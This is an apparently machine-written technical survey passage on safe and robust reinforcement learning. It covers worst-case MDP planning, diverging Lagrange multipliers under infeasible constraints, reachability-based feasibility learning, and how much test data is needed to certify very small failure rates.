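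The percentile criterion is harder to optimise, however. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that the general problem is NP-hard. The paper also notes that such guarantees are useful in practice because, if the guaranteed return is too low, stakeholders can collect more data or choose another strategy before deploying the policy.

The designer also has to specify a probability distribution over models, which the approach of Mannor and colleagues does not require. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, require less information from the designer, who supplies a series of nested sets, each with its own confidence level.

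In a 2006 paper, Xu and Mannor studied the trade-off between a policy's return under the nominal model and its worst-case return. When only the rewards are uncertain, their method finds every policy for which neither return can be raised without lowering the other. When the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the best compromise between the two returns may depend on the history of the run, and the problem is generally intractable.

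### Choosing among equally robust policies

Some of the loss from worst-case planning is avoidable. Several policies can have the same worst-case return but different returns under every other model, and the worst-case criterion ranks them equally. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose among them in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

In one example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is zero and both actions earn nothing, so every policy is optimal for a robust planner. For any other value of $\xi$, the second action is better. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi = 0.25$, the second action earns 4.5 and the first earns 2.9.

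One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. Abate and colleagues prove that every $s$-rectangular problem has a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. Their algorithm looks for one as follows:

1. It finds the policies with the highest worst-case return, and stops if there is only one.
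2. Among these, it keeps the policies with the highest best-case return, and again stops if there is only one.
3. If several remain, it compares how fast their returns change as the model moves away from the worst or best case.

They tested the second step with PRISM, a widely used tool for analysing MDPs. A simulated agent had to cross a slippery grid in as few steps as possible. For each direction, it could choose between an action with a fixed slip probability and one whose slip probability might be lower but was never higher. PRISM treated the two as equal and tended to choose whichever came first in the input file. Depending on that order, it chose the better action in 21% to 90% of states. With the second step added, it chose the better action in every state. The second step roughly doubled the running time on grids of 100 and 900 states, but added about 11% on grids of 10,000.

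The better choice does not lower the worst-case guarantee, but the method only breaks exact ties. The first step discards a policy that guarantees 9.99 instead of 10, even if it earns twice as much under every other model. A best-effort policy can also do badly under the nominal model, because doing better than the other policies under one model may be enough to keep them from dominating it. Abate and colleagues leave extending the method to nearly optimal policies for future work, and their method does not include separate safety constraints.

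### Adding robustness after training

Designers usually have to choose the uncertainty set before they train a robust agent, so trying a different size means retraining. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) instead add robustness while a trained agent is running. The agent must already have a learned model of its environment and an estimate of how valuable each state is.

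At every step, the method simulates several sequences of actions. After each simulated action, it shifts the predicted state by up to a fixed distance in the direction that most reduces the state's estimated value. It then chooses the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions. To limit errors from the learned model, it uses several versions of the model and stops looking ahead when they disagree too much.

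Herremans and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a hopping leg called Hopper and an arm called Reacher. They trained five agents for each robot under normal conditions, then changed physical properties such as the leg's mass and friction or the arm's damping. The method reduced the loss of performance in every test. On Reacher, looking ahead without the pessimistic shifts produced part of the improvement. When they removed the check for disagreement between models, performance on Reacher fell below that of the original agent.

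They also varied the size of the uncertainty set for a Hopper with a changed body mass. Performance improved at first as the allowed shift increased, was stable between 0.045 and 0.075, and was worse at 0.12. A larger set therefore does not always reduce performance, even though it can never raise the guaranteed return. If conditions differ from those in training, some pessimism can make the policy better suited to the real system.

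The method has no formal guarantee, partly because it uses values learned under normal conditions rather than worst-case values. Neither task had a safety constraint, so the results do not show how quickly feasible policies disappear as the set grows. The extra planning also slows each decision. In the timing tests, a decision in Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics card, or at most about 11 decisions a second.

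### The defence of large sets

Defenders of conservative planning point out that the guarantee covers only models inside the set. Suppose the designer of the two-route robot sets $r = 0.01$, so the robot always takes route A and earns 10 per trip. If the true collision probability on route A is 0.04, the robot breaks the 3% limit, and the original calculation doesn't bound the excess. With $r = 0.02$, the robot earns 7.33 per trip but stays within the limit, even if the estimate for route B is also too low by 0.02.

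The same objection applies to methods that limit the number of errors, because the bounds above assume that errors are independent. Suppose all 100 estimates come from one sensor, which has a 5% chance of being faulty and making every estimate wrong. Each estimate still has a 5% chance of being wrong, as in the earlier calculation, but the chance of more than 13 errors rises from at most 1% to 5%. If the sensor is faulty, a designer who prepared for 13 errors gets 100. A rectangular set covers this case as long as each true value lies within its own range.

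## What an algorithm does when no policy meets the constraint

Unbounded noise or a large uncertainty set can leave a problem with no feasible policy. If the model is known, a linear-program solver reports that the problem is infeasible. Most learning algorithms have no such check and return a policy anyway. The designer sees only a training log in which the constraint cost levels off above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising and the reward falls. The log can look the same when the problem is feasible but the agent is learning slowly.

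A designer can run the earlier feasibility check with a second agent that minimises only the constraint cost. If the agent gets this cost down to the threshold or below, a feasible policy exists. If it doesn't, a feasible policy may still exist, because the agent may have got stuck at a poor policy.

### Why the multiplier diverges

Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy, $C(\pi)$ its expected constraint cost, $m$ the lowest cost any policy can achieve, and $d$ the threshold. The Lagrangian method improves the policy for the penalised objective $R(\pi) - \lambda(C(\pi) - d)$, then updates the multiplier with step size $\eta$:

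$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k) - d)\}.$$

No policy costs less than $m$. If $m > d$, every update therefore adds at least $\eta(m-d)$, and after $k$ updates

$$\lambda_k \;\ge\; \lambda_0 + k\,\eta\,(m-d).$$

The dual problem, which looks for the multiplier with the lowest penalised value, has no solution to converge to. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest expected reward of any policy, then

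$$\max_\pi \big[R(\pi) - \lambda(C(\pi)-d)\big] \;\le\; R_{\max} - \lambda(m-d),$$

which falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves a similar result for an algorithm with a separate multiplier for each state. Where no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier's gradient is always positive and drives it to infinity.

Convergence proofs often assume step sizes that shrink but have an infinite sum. The multiplier still diverges under this assumption, but sometimes too slowly to notice. With a step size of $1/k$ at update $k$ and $m - d = 0.05$, the multiplier is guaranteed to rise by only about 0.7 over the first million updates.

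### What this does to the reward and the policy

Suppose the corridor in the stairwell example is closed and the robot has to use the stairs. At normal speed it earns 10 and averages 0.1 violations per delivery. If it crawls, it earns 4 and averages 0.08. The limit is 0.05, so neither speed is feasible.

Normal speed has the better penalised score until $\lambda$ reaches 300, where $10 - 0.1\lambda = 4 - 0.08\lambda$. With a step size of 1, this takes 6,000 updates. The robot then starts to crawl, and the multiplier keeps rising by 0.03 per update although no better policy exists. An exact optimiser would therefore end with the policy with the least violation, using the reward only to break ties.

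A learner that works from samples may do worse. After another 100,000 updates, the multiplier is 3,300. Suppose the robot can crawl in two ways with the same constraint cost, one earning 4 and the other 3. An error of 0.001 in either cost estimate changes the penalised score by 3.3, which is more than the reward difference of 1, so the learner may choose the way that earns 3.

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) explains that the gradients have the same problem. The gradient of the penalty grows in proportion to $\lambda$, which can make training unstable. Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ keeps the penalty's gradient bounded, but the gradient of the task term then shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows.

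### A threshold of zero when a safe policy exists

The multiplier can also cause trouble when the problem is feasible. Standard analyses assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a constraint cost strictly below the threshold. Constraint costs are never negative, so the condition fails when the threshold is zero.

According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), Slater's condition supports strong duality and gives a finite bound on the optimal multiplier. To derive the bound, let $R^*$ be the best reward of any feasible policy and let $\hat\pi$ beat the threshold by a margin $\zeta$. Under strong duality, the best penalised score at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ equals $R^*$. The score of $\hat\pi$ cannot exceed this, so

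$$R^* \ge R(\hat\pi) + \lambda^*\zeta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{R^* - R(\hat\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

As the margin $\zeta$ approaches zero, the bound becomes useless. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) notes that bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns, often contain a factor of $1/\zeta$ too. Liu and colleagues prove that if small violations are tolerated, the number of training episodes needed does not depend on $\zeta$, and learning is no harder than in a problem without constraints.

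A finite MDP still has a finite optimal multiplier at threshold zero, because duality for linear programs does not need Slater's condition. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy with zero cost. The penalised objective prefers $\pi_0$ to a risky policy $\pi$ only if

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{R(\pi) - R(\pi_0)}{C(\pi)}.$$

Only the deterministic policies need to be checked, and there are finitely many of them, so the largest of these ratios is finite. It can still be very large, like the penalty in Sauté RL. Suppose each run ends at its first violation, which has a cost of 1. A risky policy that gains 1 with a violation probability of one in a million then requires a multiplier of at least a million.

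Reaching that value from zero with a step size of 1 takes about a million violations, or $10^{12}$ runs. A larger step size reduces the number of violations required, but each one then raises the multiplier by more. At threshold zero the multiplier never decreases, because $C(\pi) - 0$ is never negative. Violations during exploration therefore raise the penalty permanently, even if the agent later becomes safe.

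With infinitely many actions, there may be no finite multiplier $\lambda$ that makes a safe action optimal. Suppose a robot picks a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earns reward $v$ and causes a violation with probability $v^2$. Only $v = 0$ is safe. But for any $\lambda$ above 1/2, the penalised score $v - \lambda v^2$ is highest at $v = 1/(2\lambda)$, which is positive.

### Slack variables and soft penalties

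A designer can make any problem feasible by adding a slack variable $u \ge 0$, the amount by which the policy may exceed the limit, and charging a price $\kappa$ for each unit:

$$\max_{\pi,\,u \ge 0}\; R(\pi) - \kappa u \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) \le d + u.$$

The best choice of $u$ is the actual excess, so this is the same as maximising $R(\pi) - \kappa\max\{0, C(\pi)-d\}$. Capping the Lagrange multiplier at $\kappa$ has the same effect, because the largest value of $\lambda(C(\pi)-d)$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and $\kappa$ is $\kappa\max\{0, C(\pi)-d\}$. A programmer who caps the multiplier to stop it from diverging therefore also sets a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of violation, perhaps without meaning to.

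When the corridor is closed, capping the multiplier at 200 leaves the robot moving at normal speed, while capping it at 400 makes the robot move very slowly. If the constraint can be met, a cap below the optimal multiplier can still lead the agent to violate it.

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) applies a soft penalty to a worst-case constraint. The paper calls its method "soft-constrained", but the method uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier without slack variables, a cap or a check for infeasibility. Infeasibility is a real risk because the uncertainty sets can be large. With 10 states, 5 actions, 100 observations of each state-action pair and a 10% chance of error, the paper's formula allows the worst-case model to move about 26% of the transition probability at every step.

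The algorithm also uses one transition model for both the task and the constraint, and computes it from the task cost. Its multiplier may therefore stop rising while the policy still breaks the limit under another model in the set. The only experiment was an inventory problem, where the constrained robust policy had a higher average return than the unconstrained robust one. Russel and colleagues plot only the returns, so the experiment does not show whether the policy met its constraint.

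### Minimising violation before maximising reward

Another approach is to find the smallest possible violation, then choose the best policy among those that achieve it. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, show that the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique, does this for convex problems. The method adds a squared penalty to the usual multiplier term. When the problem is infeasible, it converges to solutions of the "closest feasible problem", in which the constraints are shifted by the smallest amount that makes them feasible.

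When constraints conflict, relaxing them by the smallest total amount may be a poor compromise. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The car must brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, but a second rule limits braking to 4 m/s². Relaxing both rules equally gives 4.5 m/s², which breaks both, and the car needs 11.1 metres to stop.

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) describes a method in which the penalty on the more important constraint grows without limit relative to the penalty on the other. In convex problems, the method meets the more important constraint exactly whenever that is possible, then minimises the violation of the other, and only then optimises the objective. Here, the car would brake at 5 m/s².

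In a test, a simulated car learned from an expert driver and met pedestrians at a crossing. The policy that put pedestrian safety first had no collisions. A policy that gave the constraints equal priority collided in 14% of cases, and one with only the acceleration limit collided in 31%. The expert collided in 18%. The convex theorem does not cover these policies because they are neural networks.

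Giving strict priority to minimising violation makes less sense when a problem is infeasible only because of rare noise. Suppose one route has a collision probability of one in a billion per trip and earns a reward of 1, while another has a probability of two in a billion and earns 100. A planner with this priority takes the first route, and would do so however much more the second earned.

### Epigraph methods for stabilise-avoid control

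So and Fan study tasks in which a system must reach a goal region, stay there and never enter an unsafe region. Like the epigraph method for robust MDPs, theirs replaces the multiplier with a target. Let $h(x)$ be positive in unsafe states, and let $l(x)$ be a task cost that is zero in the goal region. For a task budget $z$, the agent minimises

$$\max\Big\{\max_k h(x_k),\;\; \sum_k l(x_k) - z\Big\}.$$

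The agent learns policies for many budgets $z$ at once, and bisection then finds the smallest budget for which this value is zero or less. Changing $z$ does not rescale any gradient, so training avoids the instability that a rising multiplier causes.

The method also gives some warning of infeasibility, because the expression stays positive at any budget if no policy is safe from the starting state. When the budget is large enough, the task term no longer matters, so the agent minimises its worst violation. The warning is only as reliable as the learned estimate of the expression's value.

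So and Fan compared their algorithm with CPPO, a Lagrangian method whose threshold they set to zero. One task was to move a simulated hopping robot to a given position, and the other was to hold a simulated F16 fighter at a low altitude within a narrow corridor. They drew the starting states at random, so some may have had no safe policy.

| Task and method | Runs with no violation | Runs that reached the goal and stayed |
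|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Lagrangian | 72.4% | 8.7% |
| Hopper, epigraph | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| F16, Lagrangian | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| F16, epigraph | 82.3% | 84.3% |

On the F16, the two methods were about equally safe, but the Lagrangian method almost never completed the task. CPPO adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller, and tuning the controller changed only how fast the multiplier rose. On a simple task where every start was feasible, both methods were safe and reached the goal in every run. This is consistent with infeasible starts causing the trouble, although the harder tasks also differ in other ways.

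### Learning where the constraint can be met

Infeasibility often affects only some states. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle blocks the road 20 metres ahead, the car has not crashed yet, but no policy can prevent a crash. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the safe set, where no violation is occurring, from the feasible set, where some policy can avoid violations forever.

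Their method, RCRL, learns the worst future violation from each state. Under the best policy for safety, this value satisfies

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a V_h^*(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The feasible set contains the states with $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. From those states, RCRL maximises reward subject to permanent safety, and from all others it minimises the worst violation.

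The agent does not know the feasible set in advance, so RCRL learns a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. In infeasible states, the multiplier rises until it hits a large cap, and the safety term then dominates the objective. A multiplier at the cap therefore marks a state as infeasible. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so it retains information about which states earlier policies could keep safe.

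On a simple system with a known answer, RCRL learned almost exactly the largest feasible set. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitudes. RCRL followed the circle closely where it could and learned not to break the limits. But it caused more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes an algorithm whose feasible region only expands from one iteration to the next and converges to the largest possible one.

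RCRL assumes deterministic dynamics and ignores improvements that leave the worst violation unchanged. If a robot has rolled three metres into a forbidden area, leaving at once and staying there forever have the same worst violation. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the discounted sum of violations instead, so leaving at once scores better than staying. But minimising the sum can favour one severe violation over many mild ones, so the designer has to decide which is worse.

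Their method, RESPO, handles noise by learning $\phi^*(s)$, the probability that a violation eventually occurs under a safest policy. If $V(s)$ is the expected reward and $V_c(s)$ the expected discounted violation, its objective from state $s$ is

$$V(s)\,\big(1-\phi^*(s)\big) \;-\; V_c(s)\,\phi^*(s),$$

with an additional constraint of zero violation, weighted by $1-\phi^*(s)$. In the deterministic case, $\phi^*$ is 0 or 1, and the objective separates feasible states from infeasible ones as in RCRL.

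Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but caused over three times as many violations. In a separate comparison, a Lagrangian method with a threshold of zero caused few violations but earned almost no reward. In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time while staying within 0.8 metres of each other if possible. With RESPO, the drones avoided the walls throughout but exceeded the 0.8-metre limit while one waited.

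Noise can still rule out permanent safety by putting a positive lower bound on the one-step risk. $\phi^*$ is then 1 everywhere, and the objective ignores reward. RESPO avoids this in practice by discounting. With a risk of 0.1% per step and a discount factor of 0.99, its estimate is about 9% instead of 100%, so the choice of discount factor implicitly sets a horizon. The multiplier also keeps rising until the algorithm's parameter bounds stop it, because the expected violation stays positive under every policy.

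Recent work keeps the division between feasible and infeasible states but changes how the agent learns. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which learns from recorded data, notes that training the policy together with its reward and safety estimates can be unstable. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, separate the two goals. One network proposes an action for the task, and a second network, the filter, corrects it. The filter minimises

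$$\|a - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\{0,\; Q_h(s,a) + \delta\},$$

where $Q_h(s,a)$ is the predicted worst violation after action $a$ and $\delta$ is a safety margin. An ordinary filter looks for the nearest safe action and has no answer if none exists. This one then moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. A perfect optimiser would come within $D^2/\lambda$ of that minimum, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions.

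The task network trains on reward alone, so the large penalty does not overwhelm its learning signal. On a simple braking task, the filter kept every feasible start safe and matched the lowest average harm from the 350 infeasible starts, while RCRL's results varied widely between training runs. The penalty still has to be large enough to enforce safety. When its maximum was a quarter of the usual value, only 0.01% of runs were safe.

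### Fallback actions

Many designers give a robot a fallback for when no acceptable action remains, usually stopping. This works only if the robot can stop without violating the constraint and remains safe once stopped. In the earlier delivery example, a robot that waits on the ledge has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, which gives it a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps. Reversing carries the same risk for one step but nearly always takes the robot off the ledge.

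A filter that uses stopping as its fallback should reject any action after which some possible disturbance would leave the robot unable to stop safely. For example, if a car needs 25 metres to stop, it is too late to check whether it can stop when an obstacle is 20 metres away.

Zhang and colleagues show the difference on a simulated humanoid robot near a protected area that represents a person. When the robot starts at rest, standing still is safe. With the filter, the robot walked without entering the area in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. After a hard push, the robot may be unable to stay upright, and trying to keep its balance can carry it into the area. The filter learned to make the robot fall away from the area instead, without a separate fallback controller.

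In the push test, 85.5% of runs were safe with the new filter, 84.5% with the best version of a simpler barrier filter and 21.5% with no filter. In runs where every method failed, the average deepest intrusion was 0.153 with the new filter, 0.165 to 0.175 with the barrier filters and 0.253 with no filter. The advantage over the barrier filters is small compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues measure how far the robot enters the area, not how hard it hits anyone, and they do not count a fall as unsafe. They also demonstrate the behaviour on a real robot but report no failure rates for it.

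Some systems cannot stop safely. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to fall back on a manoeuvre such as circling, which is safe only until the fuel runs low.

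## What finite data can establish about zero or very small risk

A fallback such as stopping is certain to be safe only if the designer knows every disturbance that could interfere with it. The deletion algorithm and the minimal-budget recursion likewise require a complete list of possible transitions. A designer who compiles that list from data can miss a rare transition, and the guarantee then doesn't hold for the real system.

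### Finding every possible transition

Castellano and colleagues calculate how much data is enough if no possible transition is too rare. They assume that every transition has probability either zero or at least some known $\mu$, and that the designer can sample the result of any action in any state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the samples then contain every possible transition if the number of samples per state-action pair is

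$$N \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

This holds because a transition with probability at least $\mu$ is absent from all $N$ samples with probability at most $(1-\mu)^N \le e^{-\mu N}$. There are $|S||A|$ state-action pairs, and each has up to $2|S|$ outcomes, because the agent can arrive in any next state with or without damage. By the union bound, at least one possible transition is absent from the samples with probability at most $2|S|^2|A|\,e^{-\mu N}$, which is at most $\delta$ by the formula. The opposite error cannot occur, because an impossible transition never appears in the data.

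For $\mu$ of one in a million, 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 1\%$, the formula gives about 16 million samples per state-action pair, or 6.4 billion in total. At one sample per second, collecting them would take about 200 years.

Castellano and colleagues still call this efficient, because detecting transitions takes fewer samples than estimating their probabilities. Seeing an event of probability $\mu$ takes about $1/\mu$ samples on average, while estimating that probability to within about 10% takes around $100/\mu$. They also compare their bound with the number of samples needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, which grows with $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ per pair. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Detection therefore takes fewer samples than finding such a policy when $\mu$ is one in a thousand,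 but more when it is one in a million.

The sampling assumption is hard to meet outside a simulator. A real robot would have to start at the edge of the stairs millions of times and would sometimes fall. Sampling in a simulator is harmless, but it shows only which transitions the simulator includes.

### Why the designer has to know $\mu$

Suppose $N$ samples of an action contain no falls. The action might never cause a fall, or it might cause one with probability $1/(100N)$, in which case $N$ samples would still contain no falls at least 99% of the time. A test that certifies the action with probability 95% in the first case must therefore certify it with probability at least 94% ($0.99 \times 0.95$) in the second. A larger sample can rule out this failure rate, but the same argument then applies to a lower one.

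No finite number of safe samples can prove that the risk of a fall is zero, although a single fall disproves it. The designer therefore has to get $\mu$, or the list of possible transitions, from knowledge of how the system works. For example, a rail along the stairwell may justify treating a fall as impossible.

### The rule of three

Safe samples do limit how large the risk can plausibly be. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, then $N$ trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

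$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If the true rate were above this limit, the designer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. At confidence level $1-\delta$, the limit is about $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, or $4.6/N$ at 99%.

Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that do not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. In a sample of 10, for example, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. The article also advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for adverse effects, since "zero events detected" can also mean that nobody noticed them.

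By this rule, the 100 safe runs of a policy in Sootla and colleagues' pendulum results are consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%.

### One failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, a designer who wants to show that a machine fails at most once in a billion hours needs three billion hours of testing without a failure. For a single machine, this would take about 342,000 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

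Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion failure probability for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait for a failure to 114 years, but they add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

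They also examine three ways to shorten the test. One is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

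Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input per day needs about 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

A designer can also run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli put this probability anywhere between zero and about 1% if the failures are not independent.

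Testing whether programs fail independently is as hard as testing the whole system. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would imply. The chance of observing a joint failure in a 100-year test would be only about 8%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were much more common than independence would imply.

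Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that no method could validate such requirements for complex software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still held this view but noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. For example, 10,000 computers that each simulate 1,000 hours per hour would cover three billion hours in 12.5 days.

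The result then depends on whether the simulator and the program that checks its outputs are correct. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that causes one failure in 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least one in a million hours, a thousand times the target, however long the simulation runs. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that they never claimed a fixed number for it. They suggest setting less stringent requirements for some systems early in their operating life.

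### The scenario approach

The rule of three assumes that the design was fixed before the test. If the designer uses the test data to choose the design, it may fit those samples better than future ones. The scenario approach accounts for this. Calafiore and Campi set it out in a 2006 paper, and Campi and Garatti sharpened it in 2008.

The designer wants to choose $x$ to minimise a cost $c(x)$ subject to a constraint $g(x,w) \le 0$ for every disturbance $w$. The scenario approach draws $N$ independent disturbances and enforces the constraint only for those. If $c$ and $g$ are convex in $x$, standard software can solve the resulting problem. The violation probability of the solution is the chance that a new disturbance breaks the constraint. With confidence at least $1-\delta$, this probability is at most $\varepsilon$ if

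$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + n\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of decision variables. The formula, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) states it, does not require the designer to know the distribution of $w$. It does assume that future disturbances come from the same distribution as the samples.

Suppose a designer wants the smallest clearance from a wall that covers a robot's sideways drift. The scenario solution is the largest drift in the sample. A new drift exceeds it with probability above $\varepsilon$ only if no sample fell in the most extreme share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. This happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same expression as in the rule of three. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, 299 samples are enough, while the simpler formula gives 800.

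With more variables, the design can adapt to more of the samples. Campi and Garatti bound the probability of a misleading sample by

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

which is the chance that fewer than $n$ of $N$ samples fall in a region of probability $\varepsilon$. According to *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024), the bound is exact for a class of problems called fully supported, so no better general formula exists. Small samples can be badly misleading. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives an example of a solution that satisfies all five sampled constraints but has a 20% violation probability.

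For a sequential problem, the designer has to decide what counts as one sample. In predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, one sample can be a sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon, and the bound $\varepsilon$ then applies to the whole plan. If each sample is a single disturbance, $\varepsilon$ bounds the risk at each step, and that risk accumulates over the mission.

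### Permanent safety from an invariant set and samples

A bound on the risk per step normally gives no useful guarantee for a system that runs indefinitely. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by using samples only until the system reaches a robust invariant set, where it stays safe forever. Their procedure assumes that the designer knows the dynamics $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, d_k)$ and the range of possible disturbances, but not the probabilities of those disturbances.

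The first stage finds the invariant set without using any samples. The algorithm looks for a polynomial $v$ that is negative outside the safe set and satisfies

$$v(f(x,d)) \;\ge\; \gamma\, v(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

for every safe state $x$ and every possible disturbance $d$. As with the discrete-time barrier functions described earlier, the system then never leaves the set where $v \ge 0$.

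In the second stage, the algorithm looks for a polynomial $h$ that is zero or negative outside the safe set and satisfies

$$h(f(x,d_i)) \;\ge\; \rho\, h(x), \qquad \rho > 1,$$

for every sampled disturbance $d_i$ and every safe state outside the invariant set. An algebraic method checks all the states at once, so only the disturbances need sampling.

Suppose the system starts with $h$ equal to some positive value $h_0$. Every step that meets the condition multiplies $h$ by at least $\rho$, which keeps $h$ positive and the system safe. Let $H$ be the highest value of $h$ in the safe states outside the invariant set. Since $h$ cannot grow past $H$ there, the system must reach the invariant set within

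$$K = \Big\lfloor \frac{\ln(H/h_0)}{\ln\rho} \Big\rfloor + 1$$

steps. For $\rho = 1.1$, $H = 1$ and $h_0 = 0.5$, this is eight steps. By the scenario approach, a new disturbance meets the condition with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in each relevant state. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$, which is 78% for $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and eight steps.

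Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on nine simulated systems with $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and 99.9% confidence. The table shows the share of the safe set that each method certified on three of them. The worst-case method requires the second condition to hold for every possible disturbance.

| System | Invariant set alone | Worst-case method | Samples, at least 80% safe | Samples, at least 50% safe |
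|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that grows with distance from the origin | 10% | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 67% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Six-dimensional system | 7% | 7% | 19% | 73% |

In all nine systems, the sampled method certified a larger region at the 80% level than either alternative. The guarantees were also conservative. In simulations of the two-species system, more than 99.6% of steps met the second condition, while the guarantee was 97%.

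The permanent part of the guarantee depends entirely on the assumed range of disturbances, which samples cannot confirm. For the first system, the formula requires about 1,530 samples. Even if all of them lie within the assumed range, by the rule of three the chance of a disturbance outside it could still be 0.2% per step. Over 1,000 steps, this evidence alone would guarantee a survival probability of only about 14%.

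If the dynamics are also unknown, the invariant set itself must be computed from data. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies the scenario approach to this case. Any such guarantee allows exceptions with probability up to $\varepsilon$, so it does not rule out the system leaving the set.

### Confidence and risk

These certificates contain two probabilities. $\varepsilon$ bounds the risk from future disturbances, and $\delta$ is the chance that the sample was so unrepresentative that this bound fails. The true risk can then be far above $\varepsilon$. Every robot that uses the certificate has the same flaw in that case, so the error does not average out across a large fleet.

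Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional samples than lowering the risk. With 16 decision variables, as in the first system in the table, the required number of samples changes as follows.

| Risk $\varepsilon$ | Chance of a misleading sample $\delta$ | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | One in a thousand | 1,528 |
| 3% | One in a billion | 2,449 |
| 0.3% | One in a thousand | 15,272 |

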